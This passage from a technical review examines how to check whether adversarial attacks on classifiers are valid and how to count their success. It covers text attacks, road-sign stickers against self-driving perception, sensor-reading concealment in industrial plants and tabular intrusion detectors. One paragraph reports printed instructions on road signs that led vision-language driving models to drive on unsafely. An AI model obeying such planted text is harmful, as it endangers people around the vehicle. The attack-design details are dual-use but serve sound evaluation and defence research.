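Many later studies check only whether altered texts keep their true labels. *TCAB* (2022), a collection of attacks on sentiment and abuse classifiers, had five workers rate each of 5,581 altered texts, and describes this as a narrower test than checking whether meaning is preserved. Attack designers have tended to get good results on it. In *A Geometry-Inspired Attack for Generating Natural Language Adversarial Examples* (2020), people labelled altered film reviews only 2% less accurately than the originals. In *A Context-Aware Approach for Textual Adversarial Attack* (2022), volunteers gave the original label to 77% of altered news texts and 84% of altered sentence pairs.

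Such figures need a baseline, because people sometimes disagree with the labels of unaltered texts too. Dyrmishi, Ghamizi and Cordy (2023) measured one in *How do humans perceive adversarial text?* by showing 378 people a mix of original reviews and reviews altered by nine word-swapping attacks. Participants chose the dataset's label for 88.78% of the originals and 71.86% of the altered texts.

It would be a mistake to conclude that the other 28% had changed label, since people missed 11% of the originals too. With two possible labels, and if people misread altered texts as often as originals, the share that really changed is

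(0.8878 − 0.7186) / (0.8878 − 0.1122) ≈ 22%.

Two of the attacks scored 55.4%, barely above chance, while four scored above 80% and didn't differ significantly from the originals. TextFooler was one of the four, at 85.9%, although its changes had scored poorly for preserving meaning in 2020. A film review can lose much of its meaning and still be clearly negative, so the validity of TextFooler's candidates depends heavily on whether a tester requires them to preserve the original's meaning or only its sentiment.

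The number of altered words did not affect whether people still gave a text its original label. A cap on changed words, the closest text equivalent of a norm budget, therefore gave no protection against label changes in this study. People did suspect more often that a computer had altered a text when more of its words had changed. Overall they suspected 60.33% of the altered texts and 21.43% of the originals. Dyrmishi and colleagues conclude that attacks on systems whose output people read should have to produce natural text, since a phishing email in odd English won't fool many recipients. Their texts were all English reviews of at most 50 words, so longer or more formal writing may give different results.

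Factual text seems to be harder to alter without changing its meaning. *OpenFact at CheckThat! 2024* (2024) describes an entry to a contest in attacking text classifiers. Human judges found that only 11% of the altered texts kept their meaning, though automatic scoring had given a much higher figure. In a sample the entrants checked, about half the texts contained false information that the originals didn't, such as describing an athlete as a maid. The entrants think part of the gap between the human and automatic scores comes from judging each text as a whole. The texts averaged six sentences, and if each sentence independently had a 70% chance of keeping its meaning, only about 12% of six-sentence texts would keep their meaning throughout.

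### Automatic checks against human judgement

Automatic checks and people don't find the same errors. In the 2023 study, LanguageTool found grammatical errors in 17.7% of the altered texts. People reported errors in 38.9% when they saw only the altered text, and said the attack had added errors in 40.6% when they also saw the original. LanguageTool found more errors as more words changed, while people found fewer. Dyrmishi and colleagues advise against replacing human judges with automatic checks when the attacked system affects people.

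But human judgments are expensive to collect for many candidates. Morris and colleagues paid 6 cents a label, or 60 cents for ten opinions on one candidate, which is affordable for a few hundred candidates. For *TaeBench*, Zhu, Bespalov and colleagues (2024) ran 25 attacks that alter toxic messages so that a detector marks them harmless. The attacks produced 936,742 candidates, of which 475,248 were distinct. Ten opinions on each distinct candidate would cost about $285,000 at Morris and colleagues' 2020 rate, and Zhu and colleagues point out that such offensive material needs skilled annotators.

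They used models to filter the texts instead. After removing duplicates and texts with bad grammar or unnatural wording, they kept a text only if two models both judged it still toxic. One was a general language model that followed written examples and was right 76% of the time. The other, a classifier they trained on about 3,200 human-labelled texts, did much better, with an F1 score (a combined measure of missed cases and false alarms) of 94%. The process kept 28% of the raw texts. People then labelled random samples of about 200 texts from each stage, and the share they considered toxic rose from 88.5% in the raw texts to 94.2% in the final set.

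That improvement came at a price, which the published figures make it possible to estimate. Before the toxicity filter there were 401,782 texts, of which people judged 87.97% toxic, or about 353,000. Afterwards there were 264,672, with about 249,000 toxic. The filter therefore removed about 68% of the texts that had lost their toxicity, but also threw away about 30% of the valid ones. Roughly three quarters of what it removed was valid. (These estimates inherit the uncertainty of the small samples.)

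Newer models do better as judges. *Hatebench in the era of safer LLMs* (2026) used a language model to label machine-written texts as hateful or not, and the model's labels matched the human labels in 86.4% of 7,838 cases and 87.6% of another 900. These texts were not attack outputs. For texts from one source, most of the mismatches were harmless texts that the judge had called hateful. In a test of attacks on hate-speech detectors, such errors would inflate the success rate, because altered texts that had become harmless would still count as valid.

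Human labels are also an imperfect standard for evaluating a judge. Morris and colleagues found that when ten people rated whether a change preserved the meaning on a five-option scale, an average of 5.09 chose the most common answer, with "agree" and "strongly agree" counted as different answers. *Eliciting Intrinsic Hallucinations in LLMs via Semantically Equivalent Adversarial Attacks* (2026) compared a model judge with two people on 150 examples, using Cohen's kappa, which is 1 for perfect agreement and 0 for the agreement expected by chance. On whether an altered text was equivalent to the original, the two people had a kappa of 0.634 with each other. The model had a kappa of 0.680 with one of them and 0.639 with the other, so it agreed with each person about as well as they agreed with each other.

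That is good evidence for using such a judge on a random sample of candidates. An attack that searches for texts the judge will accept is a harder case, because it tends to find the texts that the judge gets wrong. A tester can guard against this by having people label a random sample of the texts the judge accepted and another of those it rejected. The first sample shows how many invalid texts got through, and the second shows how many valid ones were rejected.

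## Checking validity in the physical world

A text or a program reaches the classifier exactly as the attacker wrote it, but a road sign reaches it through a camera. The attacker controls the sign but not the distance, angle or light. A tester therefore has to check that somebody can make the altered object, and that the change still has its effect in a photograph. Altered sensor readings from a power grid or a water plant need another check, because they have to agree with the physical laws of the system. If two pipes join into one, for example, the flow after the join has to equal the sum of the two flows before it.

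### Can somebody make the object?

A computer can give a pixel any colour, while a printer can produce only some colours. Eykholt, Evtimov and colleagues (2017), in *Robust Physical-World Attacks on Deep Learning Visual Classification*, attacked road-sign classifiers with printed posters and stickers. Their search for a pattern included a penalty called the non-printability score:

NPS = Σ_q Π_p |q − p|

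Here q runs over the colours in the pattern and p over the colours the printer can produce. If q is printable, its distance to one of the p is 0, so q adds nothing to the score.

Only a score of exactly 0 shows that every colour is printable. Suppose a printer can produce only the greys 0, 0.5 and 1 on a scale from 0 to 1. A grey of 0.7 scores 0.7 × 0.2 × 0.3 = 0.042. If the printer could also produce 0.6 and 0.8, the score would fall to a hundredth of that, but the distance to the nearest printable grey would only halve. Printers also reproduce colours imperfectly, so the tester has to print the pattern and test the print.

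An attacker can't alter the background behind a sign, so Eykholt and colleagues changed only the sign's surface. They also point out that a camera may miss very small changes, which makes a tight norm budget a poor fit. Instead, they made some of their stickers look like graffiti, reasoning that people see graffiti often and ignore it. In *Distilling Vision-Language Models for Robust Traffic Sign Perception in Autonomous Vehicles* (2026), two strips of paper covered about 19% of a speed-limit sign. Drivers would notice strips that large, so the validity rule has to be that drivers can still read the sign.

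### Specifying a trial

Eykholt and colleagues photographed each sign from 15 positions, between 5 and 40 feet away and up to 60 degrees to the side. They counted a position only if the classifier was right about the clean sign from there, which gives the success rate

The success rate of a targeted attack on a sign is the fraction of positions where the altered sign gets the target label, counting only positions where the clean sign gets the right label.

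They ran the test on a classifier that they had trained themselves on 17 kinds of US road sign. It was right about the clean stop sign from every position. With the graffiti-like stickers, it output the target label, "Speed Limit 45", from 10 of the 15 positions, or 66.67%. The published results for each position show where the attack failed:

| Distance | Positions | Target label |
|---|---|---|
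| 5 feet | 5 | 1 |
| 10 feet | 3 | 2 |
| 15 to 40 feet | 7 | 7 |

The rate of 66.67% depends on the choice of positions. Write s(c) for the success rate under condition c, and w(c) for how often the system meets that condition. The expected success is then

S = Σ w(c) · s(c),

where the weights w(c) add up to 1. If a car took 10% of its pictures at 5 feet, 10% at 10 feet and the rest from farther away, the expected success of these stickers would be 89%. If it took 60% at 5 feet and 20% in each of the other two ranges, the figure would be 45%. A tester who publishes the rate for each condition lets readers apply their own weights.

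The search for the sticker pattern also averaged the loss over conditions, using real photographs and simulated changes in brightness and position. Because it is an average of loss, it doesn't estimate the expected success.

For a more realistic test, Eykholt and colleagues filmed from a car that started about 250 feet away and drove at up to 20 mph, and classified every tenth frame. A second sticker design made the classifier output the target label in 84.8% of frames. On another classifier, trained mostly on German signs, the rate was 87.5%. The researchers had cropped every picture to the sign by hand. When they made the cropping partly random, the average rate fell to 70% on the first classifier and 60% on the second, though they still gave a wrong label 90% and 100% of the time, respectively.

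Simulated conditions can predict such results fairly well. *GRAPHITE* (2020) estimated that two altered stop signs would succeed under 86% and 79% of simulated conditions, and they succeeded in 97.5% and 82.1% of frames from drives past the real signs. Simulations can also be inaccurate. *The Spectrum Strikes Back* (2026) tested an infrared display that spins in front of a road sign, and found that reflections and the camera's white balance made the red of a real stop sign differ from the red in the simulation. As a control, the study also tested the display spinning with its lights off. Both classifiers labelled a 30 km/h sign correctly in every image from 5 to 20 metres, so the device's presence alone didn't cause errors on that sign.

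Many decisions can come from very few photographs. The study with the paper strips photographed one altered sign from four distances and gave each photograph to four networks. Ordinary versions of the networks were right in 6 of the 16 cases, and versions trained with the study's defence were right in 12. This apparently large improvement was measured on only four photographs of one sign.

### Wrong in 70% of frames, or wrong once

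"The classifier misread the sign in 70% of frames" and "the classifier misread the sign" can describe very different attacks. Suppose a car takes 100 pictures on its way to a sign, and each picture has the same chance of a wrong label, independently of the others. The table gives the chance that the attack succeeds under three rules.

| Chance of a wrong label per frame | At least 1 wrong in 100 frames | Most of 5 frames wrong | 60 given frames all wrong |
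|---|---|---|---|
| 2% | 87% | 0.008% | practically 0 |
| 70% | practically 100% | 84% | about 1 in 2 billion |
| 98% | practically 100% | 99.99% | 30% |

An attack that fools the classifier in 2% of video frames will nearly always produce a picture of a misread sign for the paper. A clean sign may produce one too. If the classifier misreads it in 1% of frames and the errors are independent, 63% of 100-frame approaches will include at least one error. The tester therefore has to film the clean sign as well and apply the same success rule to both.

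Real frames aren't independent. Neighbouring frames look alike, so errors tend to come in runs, which makes 60 errors in a row more likely than the table suggests. Where the runs fall also matters, because a car that misreads a sign in the first 70 of 100 frames and reads it correctly in the last 30 may still have time to react.

### From wrong labels to what the car does

The classifier in the 2017 sign tests received a picture of a sign and only had to name it. A car also has to find the sign in the whole scene, which is an object detector's job. *Adversarial camera stickers* (2019) reports that another group soon showed that the altered signs didn't fool the leading detectors of the time. Eykholt and colleagues replied with an improved version that did fool a detector.

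After detection, a tracker links detections from successive frames into a record of each object, and it is built to ignore brief errors. *Fooling Detection Alone is Not Enough* (Jia, Lu and colleagues, 2019) describes a recommended setting for a camera with 30 frames a second, in which the tracker adds an object after 6 frames of steady detection and deletes it only after 60 frames without a detection. To make the tracker delete a stop sign, an attack therefore has to hide the sign from the detector for two seconds without a break. Jia and colleagues calculate that this requires a success rate of more than 98% per frame.

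Tracking doesn't always protect the car. Jia and colleagues also tested an attack that shifts an object's apparent position, so that the tracker follows a false path and loses the real object. On 20 video clips, attacking three consecutive frames succeeded nearly every time, compared with at most 25% for attacks that only hid the object. These figures measure errors in the tracker's record of where objects are, and because the clips were recordings, the test didn't show how a car would respond.

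Wang, Luo and colleagues (2023), in *Does Physical Adversarial Example Really Matter to Autonomous Driving?*, measured how altered stop signs affect driving. They put the signs on a real road, filmed them from 45 metres down to 4, and recorded how often each detector found the sign in each of nine distance ranges. A simulated car with tracking, planning and control then drove towards a stop sign, and the simulator deleted detections to match the measured rates. A run counted as a violation if the car passed the stop line.

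They tested five pairings of an attack with a detector. The best attack hid the sign from its detector at an average rate of 71.2%, and three others at 41% to 53%. None of the five caused a violation in 10 runs at each of 25, 30 and 35 mph, though zero violations in 30 runs per pairing is still consistent with a true rate of up to about 10%. The attacks caused no violations because the detectors still found the sign while the car had room to stop. At 30 mph the car needs about 15 metres to stop, and under one of the attacks the detector still found the sign in 90.4% of frames between 15 and 20 metres away.

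The 71.2% is also much less impressive when compared with the result for a clean sign. That detector never found the clean sign beyond 20 metres, but the average counts all five of those distance ranges as complete or nearly complete successes. The same calculation for the clean sign gives 66%, so the alteration accounts for only about five points. Eykholt and colleagues counted a position only if the clean sign got the right label there, and that rule would have removed most of the 71.2%.

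Wang and colleagues then redesigned the attacks for the distances at which the car has to decide to brake, and violations rose by about 70 percentage points on average. One redesigned attack hid the sign at an average frame-level rate of 62.3%, down from 71.2% for the earlier version, and caused violations in all ten runs at 35 mph. At 25 mph, even with a further adjustment, it caused a violation in only one of ten runs. The redesigned attack was therefore better at keeping the car from stopping, despite its lower frame-level rate.

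The violation rate depends on the car's settings. The original version of that attack caused violations in 50% of runs at 35 mph with gentle braking and a tracker that deletes an object after five missed frames. It caused none with harder braking and the same tracker. Older attacks can also cause the whole system to fail. An earlier attack that hides pedestrians led to collisions in about 47% of simulated runs, and its redesigned version did so in about 82%.

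*Experimental Evaluation of Security Attacks on Self-Driving Car Platforms* (2026) cites the stop-sign result as a reason to test on real hardware in a closed loop. *AD²* (2026) explains that an open-loop test runs the driving system on recorded drives, while in a closed-loop test the system's decisions change what happens next.

*Off the Rails* (2026) found a similar gap for planners, the models that choose a car's path. In one recorded drive, a printed patch reached a 100% attack success rate on all four planners tested, but the largest increase in collision rate was from 16.7% to 33.3%. A patch with a random texture also reached a 100% success rate on one planner, without changing its collision rate. The published collision rates for this drive are multiples of one twelfth, so the increase may amount to two extra collisions.

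### Tests on commercial cars

*Fooling a Real Car with Adversarial Traffic Signs* (2019) describes its test as the first successful physical attack on a commercial sign-recognition system. *Revisiting Physical-World Adversarial Attack on Traffic Sign Recognition* (2024), presented at the NDSS security conference in 2025, reports a broader test. It notes that earlier studies had mostly attacked academic models, and it found that such attacks did much worse overall than expected on commercial systems.

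Part of the explanation may be that commercial systems commonly remember signs. After such a car has recognised a sign, it keeps the sign in memory until it has to react, even if later frames don't show it. Suppose that one correct frame is enough to store a sign, and that an attack succeeds in frame i with probability pᵢ, independently of the other frames. An attack that hides a real sign has to succeed in every frame, and one that shows a fake sign has to succeed only once:

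- hiding a sign: p₁ · p₂ · … · pₙ
- showing a fake sign: 1 − (1 − p₁)(1 − p₂) … (1 − pₙ)

With ten frames and a success rate of 50% in each, the first formula gives 0.1% and the second 99.9%. The study therefore proposes measures of success that account for this memory.

Some newer vehicles make decisions with a vision-language model, which takes both images and text as input. Researchers at the University of California, Santa Cruz and Johns Hopkins placed signs with printed instructions where such models would read them. The Decoder, a technology news site, reports a success rate above 87% in physical tests with a robot vehicle. According to heise online's *Manipulated Road Signs*, rates reached 95% in some tests but varied greatly between models. In one case the model recognised both the obstacle and the risk of a collision but still concluded from the sign that driving on was safe, so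 a test of object recognition alone would have recorded no error.

### Sensor readings that obey physical laws

Many industrial plants have an anomaly detector, a model that watches the sensor readings and raises an alarm if they look wrong. An attacker who tampers with the plant may also falsify readings to keep the alarm quiet. Unlike pixels, the readings constrain each other, much as the fields of a loan application do. Li, Yang and colleagues (2020), in *ConAML*, wrote rules for seven flow meters in SWaT, a small working water-treatment plant built for research. With F for a meter's reading and a and b for two small tolerances, the rules are

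- F301 ≤ F201
- |F401 − F501| ≤ a
- |(F502 + F503) − (F501 + F504)| ≤ b

Li and colleagues worked out these rules from the pipe layout. They then checked that every normal record satisfies the rules, and the plant's managers confirmed them.

The rules limit an attacker who controls only some of the meters. Suppose that F401 and F501 both read 1.70, that the two sums in the last rule are equal, and that both tolerances are 0.05. An attacker who can falsify only F501 and F502 can raise F501 by at most 0.05, because F401 stays at 1.70. F502 can then rise by at most 0.10. A candidate that raises F502 by 0.20 is invalid even if the detector accepts it.

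Erba, Taormina and colleagues (2019), in *Constrained Concealment Attacks against Reconstruction-based Anomaly Detectors in Industrial Control Systems*, built two attacks without writing such equations. In one, a neural network learns from recordings of normal operation and turns suspicious readings into normal-looking ones. In the other, a search uses a copy of the detector and keeps each reading within its normal range. The detectors reconstruct the readings from what they have learned about normal operation, and raise an alarm if the average error over a recent period exceeds a threshold.

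Erba and colleagues report recall, the share of moments during an attack on the plant that the detector flags. On a real water-distribution testbed with 82 sensors, falsifying four sensors lowered recall from 0.68 to 0.12. In a simulated system with 43 sensors, replaying old normal readings for every sensor lowered recall from 0.60 to 0. But replaying only some of the readings raised recall above 0.60 unless the attacker controlled about 40 of the 43, because the old readings didn't match the current ones. They also ran their attacks live on the testbed, with control of every reading. The detector caught four of five physical manipulations when the attacker didn't hide them, and none when the attacker did.

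False readings can fool a detector and still be physically impossible. Li and colleagues applied the neural-network method to a simulated power grid, and every false reading got past the detector. But more than 90% of them broke the grid's equations, and grid operators already run an error check that removes such readings, so the success rate against the whole system would be below 10%. Li and colleagues designed an attack that satisfies the equations at every step. When the attacker had no access to the real detector or the other sensors' readings, the detector caught between 4% and 28% of the false readings.

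In the grid, false readings do the damage by misleading the operator, so an attack that moves them back to nearly normal achieves little. Li and colleagues therefore count a larger L2 change as better for the attacker, whereas a norm budget limits how large the change can be. Erba and colleagues consider an attacker who has already tampered with the plant and only wants to hide it, so completely normal readings are ideal. The true label here is the state of the plant, which a tester can't recover from the falsified readings.

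Flow and energy balances can only cover quantities that the plant measures. *Physics-Attested Federated Learning* (2026) describes how engineers first derived such rules by hand from design drawings and later methods extracted them from plant records. It cites an audit of SWaT in which the extracted rules flagged 13 to 16 of 36 attacks. Some of the missed attacks affected stages without meters, where a tester also couldn't use the rules to recognise impossible readings.

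In *PIA* (2026), a language-model agent writes the checks from the plant's documentation and a recording of normal operation. The agent can use the recording to estimate how often a check raises a false alarm, and so whether the check is too strict. It has no examples of attacks, so it can only indirectly estimate what its checks miss.

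## Counting successful attacks

A tester who has a budget, a set of validity rules and a decision to watch still has to combine them into one number. This is easy to get wrong, for instance by measuring the budget on the attack's internal copy of a candidate and the decision on the saved file. The following order of work makes every check apply to the same object:

1. Write down the rules before running any attack: which inputs to attack, the distance measure and budget, the validity rules and their tolerances, the change of decision that counts, and how many tries each attack gets.
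2. Save each candidate in the form in which the system would receive it.
3. Measure the distance between the saved candidate and the clean input, and compare it with the budget.
4. Run the validity rules on the saved candidate.
5. Send the saved candidate to the deployed classifier and note the decision.
6. Record every result for that input, including the checks that the candidate failed.

The tester saves the candidate before checking it because saving can change it. Croce and Hein attacked one CIFAR-10 network with an L-infinity budget of 0.031, which is 7.905 steps on the scale from 0 to 255. If an attack raises a pixel by the whole budget, from 100 to 107.905, saving the image rounds the pixel to 108. The change is now 8 steps, or 0.0314, so the saved image exceeds the budget even though the unsaved one did not. The tester can round towards the clean value instead, to 107, but this removes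 part of the perturbation, and the image may no longer fool the classifier.

The tester can run the three checks in any order but should run all of them on every candidate. Otherwise, the tester can't tell from the records whether an attack failed because the classifier was robust to it or because the attack kept producing impossible inputs.

### One hundred inputs

Suppose a classifier correctly labels 90 of 100 clean test inputs. The tester attacks those 90 and records the result of each attack.

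| Result | Inputs | Share of the 90 |
|---|---|---|
| The loss rose | 85 | 94% |
| The classifier gave a wrong label | 60 | 67% |
| Wrong label, and within budget | 54 | 60% |
| Wrong label, within budget and valid | 36 | 40% |

The attack success rate is 40%. At least 25 inputs had a higher loss but still got the right label. Another 24 got a wrong label but failed the budget or validity check.

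The tester needs the record for each input because separate totals aren't enough to work out the 36 successes. If the tester publishes only that 60 of the 90 candidates got a wrong label and that 50 were within budget and valid, then at least 60 + 50 − 90 = 20 candidates met both conditions and at most 50 did, so the success rate could be anything from 22% to 56%. Those limits hold only if both totals describe the same candidates. In MOEVA's attack on the random forest that judged loans, the totals described different candidates, and the same arithmetic gives a rate of at least 61.82% when the true rate was 41.51%.

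The success rate also depends on the denominator. The 36 successes are 40% of the 90 inputs, but 72% of the 50 candidates that remain if the tester drops every one that is invalid or over the budget. The second rate measures how often an acceptable candidate fools the classifier, so an attack that produced only one acceptable candidate would score 100% if that candidate worked. This rate can also make a better attack look worse. If a second attack produces 70 acceptable candidates and 40 of them work, it has a higher success rate than the first on the 90 inputs (44% against 40%), but a lower rate among acceptable candidates (57% against 72%).

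Robust accuracy uses all 100 inputs. The classifier has to be right on the clean input, and no candidate may succeed against it, so 90 − 36 = 54 inputs pass. In general, if the clean accuracy is c and the success rate among correctly classified inputs is a, then

robust accuracy = c · (1 − a),

which here is 0.90 × 0.60 = 0.54. Turned round, a = 1 − (robust accuracy / c), so a reader can recover the success rate from two published accuracies. For the CIFAR-10 network with the very large logits, accuracies of 81.30% on clean images and 40.21% under PGD on the margin loss give a success rate of about 51%.

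A classifier with 60% clean accuracy and a success rate of 10% also has a robust accuracy of 54%. Anyone who compared only the success rates, 40% and 10%, would prefer it, even though it gets 40 of the 100 inputs wrong without any attack. The success rate measures what the attack adds to the classifier's ordinary mistakes, so it means little without the clean accuracy beside it. (With 90 inputs, chance alone also gives a rate of 40% a margin of about ten points either way.)

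### The unchanged-input control

A quick way to test the whole procedure is to run it on the clean inputs, as if an attack had returned them unchanged. Every distance should be zero, every input should pass the validity rules, and every decision should stay the same, so any success counted in this run comes from the procedure itself.

Suppose the system stores pictures in a compressed format, and the classifier mislabels 4 of the 90 clean pictures once they are saved that way. If those 4 are among the attack's 36 successes, the count includes errors that compression causes on its own. The tester should count a clean input as correct only if the classifier labels the saved version correctly. That leaves 86 inputs and 32 successes, a rate of 37%. Robust accuracy is still 54%, since the classifier labels the same 54 inputs correctly under attack.

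The control also measures the completeness of the validity rules, which is the share of valid inputs they accept. If 9 of the 90 real records break a rule, and the rules reject valid candidates at the same rate, the attack had about 40 successes, of which the rules accepted 36.

### Comparing published rates

Published success rates often rest on different checks. *Back in Black* (Mahmood and Rathbun, 2021) surveys 20 attacks that work without access to the model's internals, and describes each paper's definition of success by which of three conditions it requires: the classifier gives a wrong label, the attack stays within a query limit, and the altered input stays within a distance limit. The success rate is then the share of correctly classified inputs for which the attack meets every required condition.

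The survey illustrates the problem with two attacks on the same type of image classifier, Inception v3. The reported success rate is 92.2% for the Square attack and 100% for ZO-ADMM (98% in the survey's table). These rates aren't directly comparable, because Square had to stay within an L2 distance of 5 while ZO-ADMM had no distance limit. If the ZO-ADMM researchers had published the distance for each input, readers could count the candidates within 5 and compare the two attacks properly.

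By the survey's classification, 11 of the 20 papers apply a distance limit when they count successes, and only two apply all three conditions. Two others don't report a success rate, only the median size of the perturbation after a given number of queries. Mahmood and Rathbun point out that you can't tell from a median what share of the candidates fooled the classifier.

Two papers with the same switches can still be impossible to compare, because the size of the limit, the distance measure and the classifier also have to match. An attack called P-RGF has the same switches as Square and a reported success rate of 98.1% on Inception v3, but its L2 limit was about 16.43, more than three times Square's. There is also no switch for validity, which matters little in a survey of image attacks but would be a serious gap for attacks involving loans or programs.

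### A model that looks safe because the attack was wrong for it

Silva, Maia and colleagues (2026), in *Realistic Robustness Evaluation of Tabular Data Driven Models*, show what can happen when a tester does nothing beyond filtering out impossible candidates. They tried their testing tool, AURORA, on a classifier that sorts network connections into benign traffic and three kinds of attack. The classifier uses two numbers (the bytes sent and the longest gap between packets) and two categories (the protocol and the state of the connection). It was right on 99.3% of the 1,000 test records.

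The researchers ran two attacks that need only the classifier's label, HopSkipJump and the Boundary Attack, in their original form. Both come from work on images and treat every column as a number that can vary freely. The researchers then reran both with a final repair step that rounds whole-number fields and leaves exactly one option active in each category. They also ran A2PM, which starts from limits that the tester sets for each field, and here it could change a number by at most a fifth.

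| Attack, any wrong label | Rules | Changed predictions | After distance weighting |
|---|---|---|---|
| HopSkipJump | none | 81.8% | 0.12% |
| HopSkipJump | repair at the end | 42.9% | 42.9% |
| Boundary Attack | none | 68.8% | 0.1% |
| Boundary Attack | repair at the end | 9.4% | 10.2% |
| A2PM | built in | 89.2% | 89.2% |

The original HopSkipJump produced invalid records, with values as high as 247,739 in columns that should hold 0 or 1. AURORA multiplies each success rate by a weight that shrinks as candidates get further from the clean records, which reduced HopSkipJump's rate from 81.8% to 0.12%.

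The tool also gives the model a score from 0 to 100. The score is 100 minus the average of three percentages: weighted targeted success, weighted changed predictions and the relative fall in accuracy. The worst-case version uses the most damaging value of each. The same model had a worst-case score of 73, which the tool labels "robust", with the unsuitable attacks, and 13, or "not robust", with the attacks that respect the rules.

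AURORA was right to discard the impossible records, but doing so tells the tester almost nothing about the model. It shows only that attacks which ignore the rules rarely satisfy them. The tester has to search among valid records to learn whether valid attacks exist. A2PM changed the prediction on 89.2% of them in 0.17 seconds, while HopSkipJump took over three minutes. The unfiltered 81.8% was bad evidence, but it happened to be much closer to the model's real weakness than the filtered 0.12%. Silva and colleagues similarly warn that the high score reflects how a user can misjudge a model by testing it wrongly. Likewise, the loan networks seemed immune to PGD until a search that followed the rules broke them.

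Even the score of 73 is strange, because the tool doesn't weight the fall in accuracy. The three published percentages behind it are 0.14, 0.12 and 81.07. Nearly all of the deduction from 100 comes from records that the other two percentages exclude as impossible. If the tool had excluded those records consistently, the score would have been close to 100, and the model would have looked even safer.

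The repaired attacks are weaker than they need to be because the repair happens after the search has finished. The targeted version of the Boundary Attack aimed to get attack traffic labelled benign. It changed the predictions for 109 of the 737 records it tried, but 19 of those were labelled as another kind of attack because the repair had moved them.

The success rate and the rate of changed predictions also have different denominators in this run. Ninety of the 737 records reached the benign label, a success rate of 12.2%, while 109 of all 1,000 records changed prediction, a rate of 10.9%. The success rate is therefore higher, even though every success is a changed prediction. In the original version of the attack, the same 737 successes appear as 100% in one column and 73.7% in another.

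The tool's misclassification rate counts every changed prediction, including changes that help the defender. HopSkipJump changed 818 predictions and reduced the number of correct answers from 993 to 188, which is possible only if it turned 811 right answers into wrong ones, corrected six mistakes and turned one mistake into a different one. Other changes would be of little use to someone who wants to hide an intrusion. Of the 94 predictions that the repaired Boundary Attack changed when any new label would do, 59 went from attack to benign traffic, 14 went from benign traffic to attack, and 21 went from one kind of attack to another.

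### Weights or pass-or-fail

A fixed limit treats a candidate just inside it as a full success and one just outside as nothing, although nobody knows exactly where plausible records end. Silva and colleagues use weights to avoid this jump. With d for the distance from the clean record and T for a threshold, the weight is

- 1, if d is at most T;
- 1 − 0.9(d − T)/T, if d is between T and 2T;
- T / (20(d − 1.5T)), if d is above 2T.

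For the original HopSkipJump, d was 147.22 and T was 4.03, so the weight is about 0.0014, and 81.8% becomes 0.12%.

A weighted rate doesn't count successful attacks. Out of 1,000 records, 0.12% would be 1.2 records. A candidate at distance 2T has a weight of 0.1, so ten of them add up to one genuine success, and a reader can't tell the two cases apart from the rate. The formula for robust accuracy also fails, because it needs a whole number of inputs that the attack broke.

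The published figures are also consistent with a single weight for each attack, based on its median distance. Suppose 60 of an attack's 100 successes are valid records at distance 2 and the other 40 are impossible records at distance 150. The median is 2, so all 100 count in full. If 40 were valid and 60 impossible, the median would be 150 and the total would fall to about 0.14, even though 40 successes were valid. Checking each candidate separately would give 60 in the first case and 40 in the second.

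An impossible record can also keep its full weight. AURORA penalizes a broken category only when the candidate is already beyond the threshold, and the threshold allows for a change in every category at once. A connection recorded as half TCP and half UDP is well within it. The rules also check each category separately, so a UDP connection in a state that only TCP connections have would pass. Silva and colleagues mention checking dependencies between fields as a possible extension. The tool derives the threshold from the records that each attack altered successfully, so the threshold isn't fixed until the attack is over.

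The weighted rate in their table for the repaired Boundary Attack can't be correct, because it is 10.2%, higher than the unweighted 9.4%, and a weight is never more than 1. The two rates should be equal, since this attack's median distance of 2.0 is below its threshold. The published breakdown of predictions confirms the 9.4%, with 906 of 1,000 records unchanged. The error barely affects the final score, but it is easy to spot only because the breakdown was published.

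A tester who is unsure about the right budget can report the success rate at each of several budgets. This shows how quickly success grows with distance, and each rate is still a share of real inputs. Weights make even less sense for rules such as "exactly one protocol", because a record that breaks such a rule is impossible.

### Several attacks on the same input

Most evaluations run more than one attack. An attacker needs only one of them to work, so an input counts as broken if any attack produced a candidate that passed all the checks. In the example of 100 inputs, suppose another attack succeeds on 30 of the 90, and 20 of those are inputs that the first attack also broke. Together they break 36 + 30 − 20 = 46 inputs, a success rate of 51%, and robust accuracy falls from 54% to 44%. The average of the two attacks' success rates is 37%, which is not the success rate of either attack or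 of the two combined. AutoAttack and CAA, the combined attacks for images and business records respectively, both count broken inputs this way.

The Boundary Attack results from AURORA show how much counting successes from either version can add. The repaired untargeted version, which accepts any wrong label, changed 94 predictions. The targeted version changed 109, all on records that the classifier had labelled as attacks. Of the untargeted version's 94 changes, 14 were on records labelled benign, which the targeted version had skipped. Between 123 and 203 predictions therefore changed under at least one version, compared with 109 under the better version alone. A targeted attack can do better than an untargeted one because the target may steer the search in a more useful direction, and its successes also count for an attacker who would accept any wrong label.

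AURORA's standard score averages over attacks instead, so adding a useless attack makes the model look more robust. The ZOO attack found no adversarial examples against this classifier, and accuracy stayed at 99.3%. Its recorded distance is 0, so it worked much like a control with unchanged inputs. The published rates give an average score of about 66 with ZOO included, close to the 65 that Silva and colleagues report. Without ZOO, the score would be about 54, and the label would drop from "robust" to "moderately robust". The worst-case score avoids this problem, but it uses the strongest attack for each percentage, so it still leaves out records that only a weaker attack can break. A2PM left 11.3% of records correctly classified, so accuracy in the true worst case for this set of attacks is at most 11.3%.

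Running more attacks also makes it more likely that an imperfect validity check will accept an impossible candidate. If the check wrongly passes 5% of impossible candidates, and ten attacks each submit one for the same input, the chance that at least one passes is about 40%, assuming the errors are independent. Someone should therefore inspect a sample of the winning candidates, and the report should state the number of attacks and tries per input.

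### What official documents ask for

Official documents include all three checks (decision, budget and validity), but rarely together. NIST describes the main difficulty for an attacker with full access as finding a perturbation that changes the label, often with limits on its size or visibility. For other kinds of data, it adds that altered text has to preserve its meaning and that altered programs or traffic have to satisfy the application's constraints. However, in its discussion of evasion, NIST doesn't tell testers to check the three separately or explain how to count the results.

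In one real case described by NIST, researchers found 100 adversarial examples among 4,600 samples that a commercial phishing detector had marked as uncertain. The attackers had used simple techniques such as cropping, masking and blurring, which a small norm budget would mostly exclude. The detector passes uncertain samples to human analysts, so whether the 100 count as successful attacks depends on whether the definition of success includes an "uncertain" result.

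ISO/IEC 24029 is a series of international standards on the robustness of neural networks. Part 2 (ISO/IEC, 2023) covers formal verification. The user defines a domain, which is the set of inputs to consider, such as all valid 8-bit colour images. A stability criterion then assesses whether a classifier's decision holds for every input in the domain. The domain therefore combines the budget and validity conditions, while the decision is assessed separately. This works for a proof, which covers a whole set at once. An attack test produces one candidate at a time, and the tester needs to know which condition a failed candidate did not meet. Part 2 also requires two networks to have the same task, domain and objective before anyone compares them on such a criterion, which is close to what Mahmood and Rathbun ask of success rates.

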